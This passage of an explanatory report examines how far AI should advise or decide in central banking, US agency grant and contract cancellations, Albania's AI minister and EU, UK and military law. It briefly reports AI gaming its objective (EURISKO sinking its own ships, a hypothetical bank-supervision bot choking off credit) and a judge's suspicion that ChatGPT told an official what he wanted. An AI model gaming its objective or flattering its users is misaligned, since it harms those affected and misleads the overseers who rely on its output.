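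Software told on the Friday to find the best lawful rescue would have ruled out the one the government adopted on the Sunday. In severe crises, the law often blocks the most effective rescue, according to *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023). The paper cites the legal scholar Katharina Pistor, who found that politicians and courts tend to accept suspending the law in such cases. Elected leaders then take charge, because only they have the legitimacy to change the law or move large sums from one group to another.

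### BoB, the Bank of England Bot

VoxEU's *Artificial intelligence as a central banker* imagines an AI supervisor called BoB, the Bank of England Bot. BoB could collect data, make forecasts and check whether banks follow the rules. In a crisis that gave officials only hours or days to respond, BoB could assess the situation and leave them free to decide.

The risks the column describes begin when BoB acts alone. In the 1980s a program called EURISKO beat its human opponents in a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships, which made the rest of the fleet faster. BoB might do something similar in finance. If it were judged on the number of bank failures, it could do well by stopping banks from lending to anyone who might not repay, and many sound businesses would lose access to credit.

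The column's assumption that BoB cannot adjust its objectives is outdated, because current language models can follow new instructions. But someone with the authority to do so must still give those instructions, and in the Credit Suisse case that was the government.

Predictability is a more lasting problem. Central bankers are deliberately vague about whom they would rescue, so that banks don't take extra risks expecting help. A machine with fixed rules can't stay vague, since banks can work out what it tolerates by watching its decisions. Programming it to respond randomly would be unfair to banks that expect equal treatment, and banks could eventually learn the pattern anyway.

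BoB would also have few crises to learn from. A typical developed country has a systemic financial crisis in one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details. Danielsson calls the result "wrong-way risk", meaning that people come to trust AI because it does well in normal times, but it has learned least about the rare events in which they need it most. Human officials have the same few cases to learn from, so their confident advice in a crisis also deserves doubt.

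### Six criteria for handing over a task

Danielsson and Uthemann propose six criteria for judging whether a task suits AI. The table simplifies their ratings. They do not rate interest-rate advice, so the ratings in that column are this report's own, based on their criteria.

| Criterion | Fraud detection | Routine supervision | Interest-rate advice | Resolving a large bank's failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
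| Data to learn from | Ample | Ample | Ample, but old patterns can break when policy changes | Rare |
| How much the rules change | Very little | Very little | Little | Completely |
| Objectives | Clear | Mostly clear | Stated, with disputed trade-offs | Complex |
| Who has authority | One decision maker | One decision maker | A committee | Several authorities |
| Who is responsible | Mostly clear | Clear | Clear | Often unclear |
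| Cost of mistakes | Small | Moderate | Moderate to severe | Severe |

Fraud detection is the easiest task to delegate, because a bank can unblock a payment that the software stopped by mistake. The VoxEU column predicts that AI will improve the forecasts given to the committee that sets interest rates. The members would still have to decide how much unemployment to risk for lower inflation.

Routine supervision is less suitable for delegation than its ratings suggest. Clear and stable rules help the supervisor's software, but they also make it easier for the banks' software to find ways around them. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives examples such as borrowing that does not show up as borrowing, and a portfolio adjusted to pass an official stress test with no change in its real risk. Also, if a bank appeals against a ruling by the supervisor's software, there may be nobody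 who can explain the ruling.

The ratings also assume that officials know which kind of case they have. Danielsson and Uthemann rate the failure of a small bank as much easier than that of a large one, with a clear objective and moderate costs. But a case can move from one category to the other. Danielsson (2026) points out in *The global financial system in 2026* that Silicon Valley Bank, a lender to technology firms, was not on the official list of banks whose failure threatened the system, yet the US authorities gave its depositors the protection of a systemic rescue. An AI with authority over smaller failures would have had authority over this one until politicians decided that it was different.

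### $42 billion in a day

Silicon Valley Bank announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold securities and needed new capital. The next day its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, and the bank ended the day with a negative cash balance of $958 million, Fortune (2023) reported. Managers expected customers to take out another $100 billion on 10 March, according to the Federal Reserve's review, but California's regulator closed the bank first.

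If customers had withdrawn the $42 billion evenly over ten hours, the bank would have lost $70 million in deposits a minute, or $4.2 billion during a one-hour meeting of officials. It would have lost $10 billion during the same meeting a day later.

The table uses figures from the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023).

| Bank | Deposits or funding lost | Time |
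|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois, 1984 | 30% | 10 days |
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | 10.1% | 16 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | 25%, with another 62% expected the next day | 1 day |
| First Republic, 2023 | 57% | About 7 to 14 days |

The St. Louis Fed's essay argues that smartphones and other new technology explain only part of why bank runs have become faster. Large companies could already move money electronically in 1984, and newer technology probably saved depositors between a few hours and two days. Silicon Valley Bank's customers were unusual because many shared the same venture capital backers, who advised them to withdraw, and only 6% of the bank's deposits were insured. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) found that 22 banks suffered runs in March 2023 and that a small number of large depositors drove them.

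The Federal Reserve also lost far more time before the run than during it. In 2020, 2021 and 2022, its examiners found weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to downgrade the bank when it failed. The review called the Fed's approach "too deliberative". Faster routine supervision, which Danielsson and Uthemann consider well suited to AI, might therefore have helped more than a faster rescue.

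### Why AI may make runs faster

Danielsson expects AI to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Banks try to make money on perhaps 999 days out of 1,000 and try to survive on the other, when whoever sells first gets the best price. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse was among the slowest and lost $5.5 billion. AI now does much of the work in the departments that manage banks' cash, so software could increasingly decide when to sell. Systems from the same few suppliers might also decide to sell at the same moment.

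This forecast is based mainly on theory and on older trading programs, such as those that helped cause the crash of October 1987. Danielsson accepts that AI could also calm a market by judging that a shock is minor and buying while others sell. Its choice to buy or sell would depend partly on whether it expected the central bank to act in time.

A simplified calculation shows why. Let *c* be the cost to a bank of pulling its money out of a shaky market, *L* its loss if it stays and others leave, *p* the probability that they leave, and *h* the probability that central bank help arrives in time to prevent the loss. Leaving is cheaper on average when:

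*p*(1 − *h*)*L* > *c*

Suppose *c* is 1, *L* is 20 and *p* is 0.1. If the bank expects no help, staying has an expected cost of 2, so it leaves. If it thinks help is 80% likely to arrive in time, the expected cost falls to 0.4, so it stays. Other banks make the same calculation, so *p* also falls. If a committee needs a day to meet, *h* is close to zero in a crisis that lasts an hour.

### Loans that start automatically

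In a paper for the Systemic Risk Centre, Danielsson and Uthemann (2025) propose that authorities set up lending facilities that open automatically when the market meets a preset condition. The central bank would release cash while the banks' software was still calculating whether to join a run. If the banks believed that the facilities would open, the run might never start and the central bank might not have to lend anything.

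Such a facility would have delegated authority. Officials would use their judgment beforehand, in choosing the condition, the interest rate and the collateral, much as commanders do in setting the limits for automatic air defence. In the cost model of advice and delegation, a fast run makes delay so harmful that even careful review is not worth waiting for.

Stock exchanges already delegate in this way. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below its previous close, and nobody has to approve the halt. This happened on four days in March 2020. But a halt is a much smaller decision than a loan, because it applies to everyone, uses no public money and lasts only minutes.

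Even so, trading halts can backfire. In January 2016 China suspended its new halt rule after four trading days, two of which the rule had cut short. Regulators thought that investors had rushed to sell before the market shut. Danielsson adds that AI strategies may span several markets, so a halt in one can spread the trouble to others. For example, a fund that needs cash and cannot sell shares might dump bonds instead.

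### Gaming the trigger

A published trigger for emergency loans would encourage similar behaviour. Suppose the facility opens when a bond's price has fallen 10%, and the price is already down 9.5%. A bank with $20 billion of these bonds sells $500 million of them at a 3% discount, which costs it $15 million but pushes the price past the trigger. If it can then borrow against the other $19.5 billion for a year at one percentage point below the market rate, it saves $195 million in interest.

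Charging more than the normal market rate would remove that profit, while banks that could not borrow elsewhere would still use the facility. A known trigger can also discourage some attacks. Daníelsson (2025) argues in *AI and financial stability* that if traders know the central bank will step in after a given fall, they have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays only if prices fall further. A good design therefore also has to make reaching the trigger unprofitable.

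Choosing what the trigger should measure is harder. The 1987 crash wiped out about $600 billion of US share values in a day and did almost no damage to the wider economy. Before the 2008 crisis, all subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) were together worth less than $1.2 trillion. Daníelsson and colleagues calculate that losses would have stayed below $300 billion even if half of the borrowers had defaulted. The subprime losses nearly brought down the financial system because they revealed links between institutions that nobody had noticed. A facility set to open at losses of $400 billion would have opened in 1987 but not in response to the subprime losses.

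### When the politics has moved

Even a trigger that correctly detected a run could carry out a policy that the government had abandoned. On Thursday 9 March 2023, the official policy was that Silicon Valley Bank's uninsured depositors might lose money. By Sunday, regulators had promised to cover every deposit there and at Signature Bank, and the Fed had announced a new lending programme, Rappler reported. The programme needed the US Treasury's approval and offered loans of up to a year, according to GAO (2023), the audit office of Congress. It lent against bonds at face value, although many had lost market value. An automatic facility designed a month earlier would probably not have offered such generous terms.

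A facility could also be too generous. One designed just after March 2023 might protect every large depositor at every bank. Danielsson thinks governments should save their resources for truly systemic shocks, because each rescue leaves less money and credibility for the next. If a future government agreed, it would have to change the facility before the next run, probably at a time when few politicians were thinking about banks.

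An emergency loan can be hard to reverse even though the bank has to repay it. If the bank turns out to be insolvent, the loan will already have let the fastest depositors withdraw all their money, and the losses will fall on the remaining creditors, the deposit insurer or the public. The loan will then have determined who bears the losses, which is the part of the objective that governments settle politically.

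As a safeguard, a central bank could lend automatically only to banks that supervisors consider sound. Silicon Valley Bank might have passed that test, because supervisors still rated its liquidity satisfactory despite fundamental weaknesses. Emergency loans alone may not have been enough to save it. Scott and Kortje note in *Lender of Last Resort* that Silicon Valley Bank, Signature and First Republic all asked the Fed for cash and still collapsed.

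Automation is therefore easiest to justify for a small, temporary loan, made against good collateral at a penalty rate, that gives officials a night or a weekend to decide what to do. Lawmakers could make the facility expire every year unless they renewed it, which would force them to review its terms. A capped loan might not stop a run as large as Silicon Valley Bank's, and banks' software would take that into account. Raising the cap would make the promise to lend more convincing but leave less of the decision to elected leaders.

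### Whether AI can stay an adviser

Central banks mostly keep AI in an advisory role. Daníelsson told a conference on bank supervision in December 2025 that people still make most decisions in finance, though the industry is moving towards systems that act under human supervision. In August 2026 he said that officials still rely on inspections, conversations and PDF reports, some of which the banks' machines now write.

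Official discussion in 2025 and 2026 has focused more on the risks of AI in the economy and the banks than on which decisions a central bank should reserve for people. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025) draws on a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. It lists excessive trust and speed among five features of AI that could amplify those threats, and recommends changes to regulation and supervision. In the United States, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, set up a task force in 2026 to study AI's economic effects and what they mean for the Fed. *The AI Threat to Financial Stability* (Judge, 2026) criticises his announcement for leaving out financial stability.

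Daníelsson doubts that a promise to "always have a human in the loop" would last if AI saved enough money. He and Uthemann also think that limiting AI to an advisory role may protect less than it seems to. If officials receive one sensible plan and one disastrous one from the system, they have little choice but to accept the sensible one. Nixon's departments hoped to steer him in the same way. After some years, the central bank may no longer employ anyone who could draw up an alternative.

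They recommend taking advice from several systems on important questions, and using different systems from those the banks use. That is getting harder, because only a few companies make the most capable models. The Bank of Korea runs its own platform on a Korean model, but Danielsson expects most authorities to end up using the same models as the banks they supervise. If those models all missed the same weakness, officials might take their agreement as confirmation, as the Patriot command centre did with its two batteries.

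## Cancelled US humanities grants and Albania's AI minister

In early April 2025, more than 1,400 scholars, museums and other recipients of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, received letters ending their funding. The letters carried the name of the NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, who later testified that he had not known ChatGPT helped select the grants to cancel. In September 2025, by contrast, Albania's government presented a chatbot called Diella as a minister, but there is no public sign that Diella has decided any government contracts.

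### One question for every grant

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. In response, staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the grants awarded since January 2021 for their connection to DEI and related subjects. In March the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, sent two officials in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, to the NEH. The federal judge who heard the case wrote that neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before joining the administration (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*).

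Fox used ChatGPT to look for reasons to cancel the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

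The words "at all" set a very low threshold, since most work in the humanities has some connection to a culture or a group of people. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, because the project would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. It also answered yes for old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments, and a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas.

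McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is possible, but the wording of Fox's question alone could explain many of the answers. If Fox had asked whether promoting DEI was a project's main purpose, ChatGPT would probably have returned "yes" much less often. Fox's choice of words was therefore a policy decision, much like the Israeli officers' choice of a threshold for Lavender.

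Fox's question also left out the law that created the NEH, which directs the agency to support work reflecting the diversity of American culture, including the cultures of minority and tribal communities. The president's orders conflicted with that mandate but applied only as far as the law allowed. Reconciling the two required legal and political judgment, so a yes to the question could not settle whether the NEH should stop funding a project.

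### How much a label changed

McMahon counted 1,057 grants that DOGE cancelled because of a DEI label. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived. Cavanaugh agreed under questioning that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list of grants to keep.

| | Cancelled | Kept | Share cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as DEI | 1,057 | 0 | 100% |
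| Not labelled as DEI | About 420 | About 40 | About 91% |

The second row comes from subtraction, and the totals come from different lists, so the 91% is approximate. DOGE's final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings, so ChatGPT may not have produced every label. Even so, the comparison suggests that a yes was enough for cancellation and that a no rarely prevented it. Adam Wolfson, another senior NEH official, testified that the aim had widened from cutting DEI grants to cutting any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities.

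This weakens the idea that a chatbot decided what to cancel. Fox and Cavanaugh seem to have wanted to cancel nearly all the grants, and ChatGPT gave them a written reason for many of the cancellations. But the table cannot show what they would have done without ChatGPT. If they had started with a few hundred labelled grants instead of more than 1,000, they might have met more resistance or kept more grants.

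### McDonald's name on the letters

Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into the spreadsheets he used to choose which grants to end. He called them an "intermediary step", which implies that a person checked them afterwards. But the government could not point to one case in which he had read an explanation, disagreed with it and kept the grant. Under questioning, he defended some of the labels. He said a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, an attack on Black Americans during Reconstruction, counted as DEI because it was "focused on a singular race".

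McDonald saw the explanations, though not where they came from, and objected to some. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that the NEH had no justification for cancelling a project if the explanation itself showed no DEI component. He added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff then drafted the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from addresses outside the agency. McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider", but could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon called his name on the letters a "fig leaf".

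When McDonald disagreed, his objection changed nothing. That is much better evidence that he had lost control than a high rate of agreement would have been. In normal years, NEH chairs accept more than 90% of the recommendations they get from the National Council on the Humanities, a panel of private citizens that advises on applications. They do so because experts have already read the applications, and a chair who doubts a recommendation can reject it.

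A scholar who received one of the letters could not have known any of this. The version dated 1 April cited the president's agenda and the agency's new priorities, and mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. When grant recipients sued, the government at first gave the court 27 documents, none of which described the use of AI. At that stage McMahon found that the plaintiffs had not shown that DOGE probably exceeded its authority. She ordered the government to search again, and it produced about 3,700 more documents. From these and the officials' testimony, she concluded that DOGE had made the decisions.

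On 7 May 2026, McMahon accepted the plaintiffs' three main arguments, set out in the American Historical Association's *Memo of law in support of motion for summary judgment* (2026). She ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by punishing viewpoints the administration disliked, that they violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by using race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel, and that DOGE had no legal power to cancel NEH grants. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from enforcing them, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately.

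The government had argued that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon replied that the classifications were the government's own because officials had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers. Under her reasoning, the people who used the software are responsible regardless of how much its answers changed the outcome.

The case also differs from Aghion and Tirole's model, in which real authority goes to whoever has learned what the projects are worth. Fox and Cavanaugh knew very little about the projects. They got their way because they controlled the list and sent the letters, and ChatGPT's explanations made the list look as though someone had assessed each grant.

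### "Munchable" contracts at Veterans Affairs

DOGE used a similar method at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans. Trump had ordered a review of all the department's contracts within 30 days. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, wrote a program that had a language model label contracts "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, unless they were "directly supporting patient care". The news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of the code and instructions in June 2025.

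The instructions partly explained that phrase. In the extracts that ProPublica printed, for example, contracts for medical records systems directly supporting patient care were classed as not munchable. But many contracts support patients indirectly, such as one for servicing a hospital's boilers, since surgeons cannot operate in an unheated building. Whether the VA could do without such a contract depends on whether its own staff could take over the work, and ProPublica concluded that neither Lavingia nor the model had the knowledge to make such decisions.

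The program also made factual errors. ProPublica found that it recorded more than 1,000 contracts as worth $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Those entries would total more than $34 billion. An official looking for large savings could have spent the 30 days on contracts that would save almost nothing.

Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody had cancelled a contract "without human review". He said he had put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and given it to VA employees, and that others decided which to cancel. He also said he was sure mistakes had been made. By his account, which may be accurate, the program had an advisory role, but many people inside the department told ProPublica they could not see who made the final decisions.

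Comparing the program's list with the contracts the VA cancelled would help show whether reviewers made the decisions. If they kept half of the munchable contracts, they were probably exercising judgment, but if they kept almost none, the program's list may in effect have been the decision. The wrong prices offer another test. Anyone who opened a $35,000 contract should have noticed that it was not worth $34 million, so reviewers who left the error in the file probably never opened the contract.

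Outsiders have not had reliable records for either test. ProPublica reported that, according to lawmakers, the VA gave Congress incomplete and inaccurate lists of cancelled contracts. Democratic members of a Senate committee counted 655 cancellations, dozens more than the department had disclosed (ProPublica). Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations and the use of AI (ProPublica). The evidence that people made the final choice at the VA is therefore much weaker than the evidence about the NEH, where a lawsuit made the emails public.

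### A minister missing from the cabinet decree

Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would oversee all public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times (2025). Albania has struggled with corruption for decades and needs to reduce it to join the European Union.

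Diella was not among the 16 members of the new cabinet that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September, the German broadcaster DW reported. The decree instead gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". (DW places this in Article 2 of the decree, and Tirana Times in Article 3.) DW adds that Diella has no legal existence. Rama's announcement had therefore given Diella a title without formal authority, and the decree made Rama answerable for whatever Diella did.

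Three days later, Diella appeared on a screen in parliament as a woman in traditional dress and said in a speech that it was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025). This claim was more modest than Rama's promise and has so far been more accurate. In January 2026 Alfapress, relaying a New York Times report, described Diella's practical work as helping citizens apply for government services online. This had removed one opportunity for officials to demand bribes for documents and appointments. Diella's planned work summarising bids for government contracts had not yet begun.

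Later announcements suggest that the delay continued. The Media and Information Agency's undated notice *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, apparently from September 2026, reported that the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, hoped to bring AI into public procurement by the autumn of the following year. If that date is right, the AI minister for procurement would start that work about two years after its appointment. In November Rama announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work beside Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

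The government has also stopped suggesting that software will decide. Rama presented a new system in which a central office will handle purchases for ministries. According to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, technology will support every step, but people will make the decisions. The Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault had earlier described a similar plan, in which a procurement expert would review each of Diella's recommendations before it became official.

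### Where a tender can go wrong

Even if Diella only gives advice, it could acquire real authority, because the work planned for it goes well beyond reading bids. According to McCarthy Tétrault, that work includes drafting the description of what the government needs, setting price limits and specifying which firms may apply. Suppose the rules for a road contract require ten years' experience and a depot within 50 kilometres, and only one firm has both. A reviewer could approve those rules as sensible without knowing that no other firm qualified.

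Honest scoring doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose one builder scores 70 out of 100 on price and 90 on quality, and another scores 90 on price and 70 on quality. If price counts for 60% of the total, the second builder wins by 82 to 78. If it counts for 40%, the first wins by the same margin. The goal of "value for money" doesn't determine which weight is right. Software that cannot take a bribe will apply whichever weight it is given, so someone who wants to rig the tender only needs to influence the person who picks the weight.

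The people who build and run the software are another weak point. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director, its deputy director and the owners of two technology companies. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash. The investigation was still under way a year after Diella's appointment, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

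The charges are unproven, and the reported accusations concern tenders, not anything Diella told citizens. They still undercut Rama's argument that a machine minister would be immune to bribes. Rama assumed that the danger lay in the official who picks the winning bid. If the charges are true, the agency responsible for replacing that official was corrupt and could have influenced every tender Diella handled.

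People seeking to hold someone responsible for Diella have had to turn to the people and organisations behind it. Anila Bisha, an actor, sued over the use of her face and voice for the character and asked for €1 million in damages. Her claim names the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama, DW reported. If Diella helps to award a contract unfairly, a losing bidder will presumably also have to pursue the people and organisations behind it.

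### Cabinet seats and board votes

Other governments have given AI systems more clearly defined roles. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that its National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in October 2025 and gave a system called SKAI a vote on its board of directors.

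A vote sounds like more power than advice, but it may well be less. Suppose a board has eight human directors and one machine, decides by simple majority, and each director votes independently. The machine's vote changes the result only when the other eight split evenly. If each director has a probability *p* of voting yes, the chance of an even split is:

70 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*)⁴

The 70 is the number of ways to choose four directors out of eight. If each director is equally likely to vote yes or no, the machine decides 27% of motions. But boards usually agree, and if each director votes yes 90% of the time, the machine decides about 0.5% of motions.

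Suppose instead that the AI has no vote but writes the briefing. Before reading it, each of the eight directors has a 90% chance of supporting an investment, so the motion is almost certain to pass. If a critical briefing lowers each director's chance of support to 40%, the motion gets the five votes it needs only about 17% of the time. These numbers are invented, and few briefings would persuade directors that strongly, but the example shows how the Emirati system could influence more decisions than the Kazakh one, even though only the Kazakh one has a vote.

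The minutes of such a board would record the machine's vote but leave out most of its influence. The NEH letters were similarly incomplete, naming the chairman but not the people and software that had selected the grants. A board could measure the machine's influence by recording each director's view before sending out the machine's analysis, as the researchers did with the pathologists. It would also need to record who chose the questions for the machine to analyse.

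## When the law treats a recommendation as a decision

Under EU law, a company that only supplies a score can count as making the decision, even if another company signs the refusal letter. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The rules on military AI mostly use a simpler test of whether a person stands between the software and the weapon.

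### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA's software estimates how likely people are to pay their debts, and the agency passes the scores to lenders. One lender refused a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant, known in the case as OQ, asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but would not reveal how much weight each factor carried, which it considered a trade secret. It added that it only informed its customers, who made the decisions themselves. Hesse's data protection authority declined to act, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. In October 2021, that court asked the CJEU to interpret the law.

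Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* notes that the word "solely" had long been a concern. Read literally, it would let an organisation avoid the article by having a clerk sign whatever the software produced.

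The CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it in choosing whether to make, carry out or end a contract. One reason was to protect people's right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions that affect them. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could have demanded that information from the lender, which did not have it, but not from SCHUFA, which did.

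In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the CJEU considered who had real authority, even though the lender had formal authority. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the holding relies on the Wiesbaden court's description of the facts, in which a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The ruling therefore does not make every credit score a decision. The CJEU also left it to the German court to determine whether national law validly authorised the scoring.

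### Proving that the score decides

A high refusal rate is weak evidence by itself. Suppose 100 applicants have poor scores. Ninety of them also have files that any careful loan officer would reject, while the other ten have strong files.

| | Weak files refused | Strong files refused | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers follow the score | 90 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 99 |
| Officers judge the file | 90 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 92 |

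Both banks refuse almost everyone with a poor score, but only the first lets the score decide when the applicant's file supports a different outcome. A court would need to see how each bank handled those cases.

It would also need to know what happened to people with good scores. DOGE cancelled every humanities grant that carried a DEI label and about 91% of the rest. Under the "almost all cases" standard alone, the label would count as the decision, even though most of the labelled grants would probably have been cancelled without it.

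In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal also examined the role of human reviewers, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed on suspicion of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown their role was much more than symbolic.

The CJEU strengthened the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she had a right to an understandable explanation of how the system had actually used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the company could tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company wanted to protect a trade secret, it had to show the material to a regulator or court, which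 would weigh the secret against her rights.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as fully automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, which makes explicit that a token signature isn't enough. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written with the law firm Shoosmiths for public bodies, says review should be timely, meaningful and competent.

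The British test is about what the reviewer does, while the SCHUFA test is about how much the outcome depends on the score. They could lead to different results for an officer who spends an hour on every file but always follows the score. Her involvement looks meaningful, but she may still be drawing strongly on the score. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU issued it after Brexit.

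UK law on automated decisions changed on 5 February 2026 from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation can now let software make many significant decisions if it tells people and lets them contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The Public Law Project objected in its *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* that this removed the existing right to meaningful human involvement, except in decisions that use especially sensitive data such as health records.

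Ministers can also change what the test means. The parallel rules for the police, under the heading *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) in the Data Protection Act, let the Secretary of State make regulations on whether a given kind of case counts as having meaningful human involvement. A minister could use this power to rule out 20-second approvals, or to declare them sufficient if staff were short.

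### Designing for oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems before anyone relies on them. Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk systems, including many that assess people's credit, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when a system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

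Awareness may not achieve much, since in the study of West Point cadets, those who knew more about AI were no better at resisting wrong advice. Article 14 sets a more concrete rule for software that identifies people from their faces or other biometric data. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But if both are looking at the same blurred photograph, the second person may add as little as the second Patriot battery did near Karbala.

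These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026, EU institutions agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption would not apply to a police force that used the same software for policing. EU law therefore regulates software that recommends refusing a loan more closely than software that recommends a military target.

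### Weapons that select and software that suggests

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, was reissued in January 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The word "appropriate" sets no minimum time for that judgment and does not require a person to approve each shot. Designers can meet the standard by having commanders decide where and when to switch a weapon on and what it may attack, as crews do with automatic air defence.

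The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find and rank possible targets. The directive treats finding and ranking as functions of a weapon, so it largely does not cover software that sends a ranked list to an officer, who then orders a strike with an ordinary bomb.

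Oddly, this means a new missile that picks out one vehicle by itself may need senior officials' approval before development and again before use, while a program that proposes 1,000 targets a day needs no such review under the directive, as long as people select the targets. The law of war and the military's own targeting procedures still apply to those strikes, but neither requires anyone to check how far the officer relied on the list.

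International talks have the same focus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites UN guidance that defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In November 2026 the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on these weapons. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating such rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

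The convention works by consensus, so either country could block the proposal. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a binding protocol. By Friday night, the proposal was for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, both had been removed, and the parties agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

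Government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. It is a small step forward, since the experts' previous task was only to formulate elements of an instrument. But Russia and the United States can still refuse binding rules in 2028.

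Even a strong treaty might not restrict target recommendations. The director of Stop Killer Robots included "AI in the targeting cycle" in her criticism of the outcome, but a treaty that followed the UN definition would not cover a target list that officers approve. States would have to widen the definition, and armies that already use such lists would probably resist.

### A limit written into a supplier's contract

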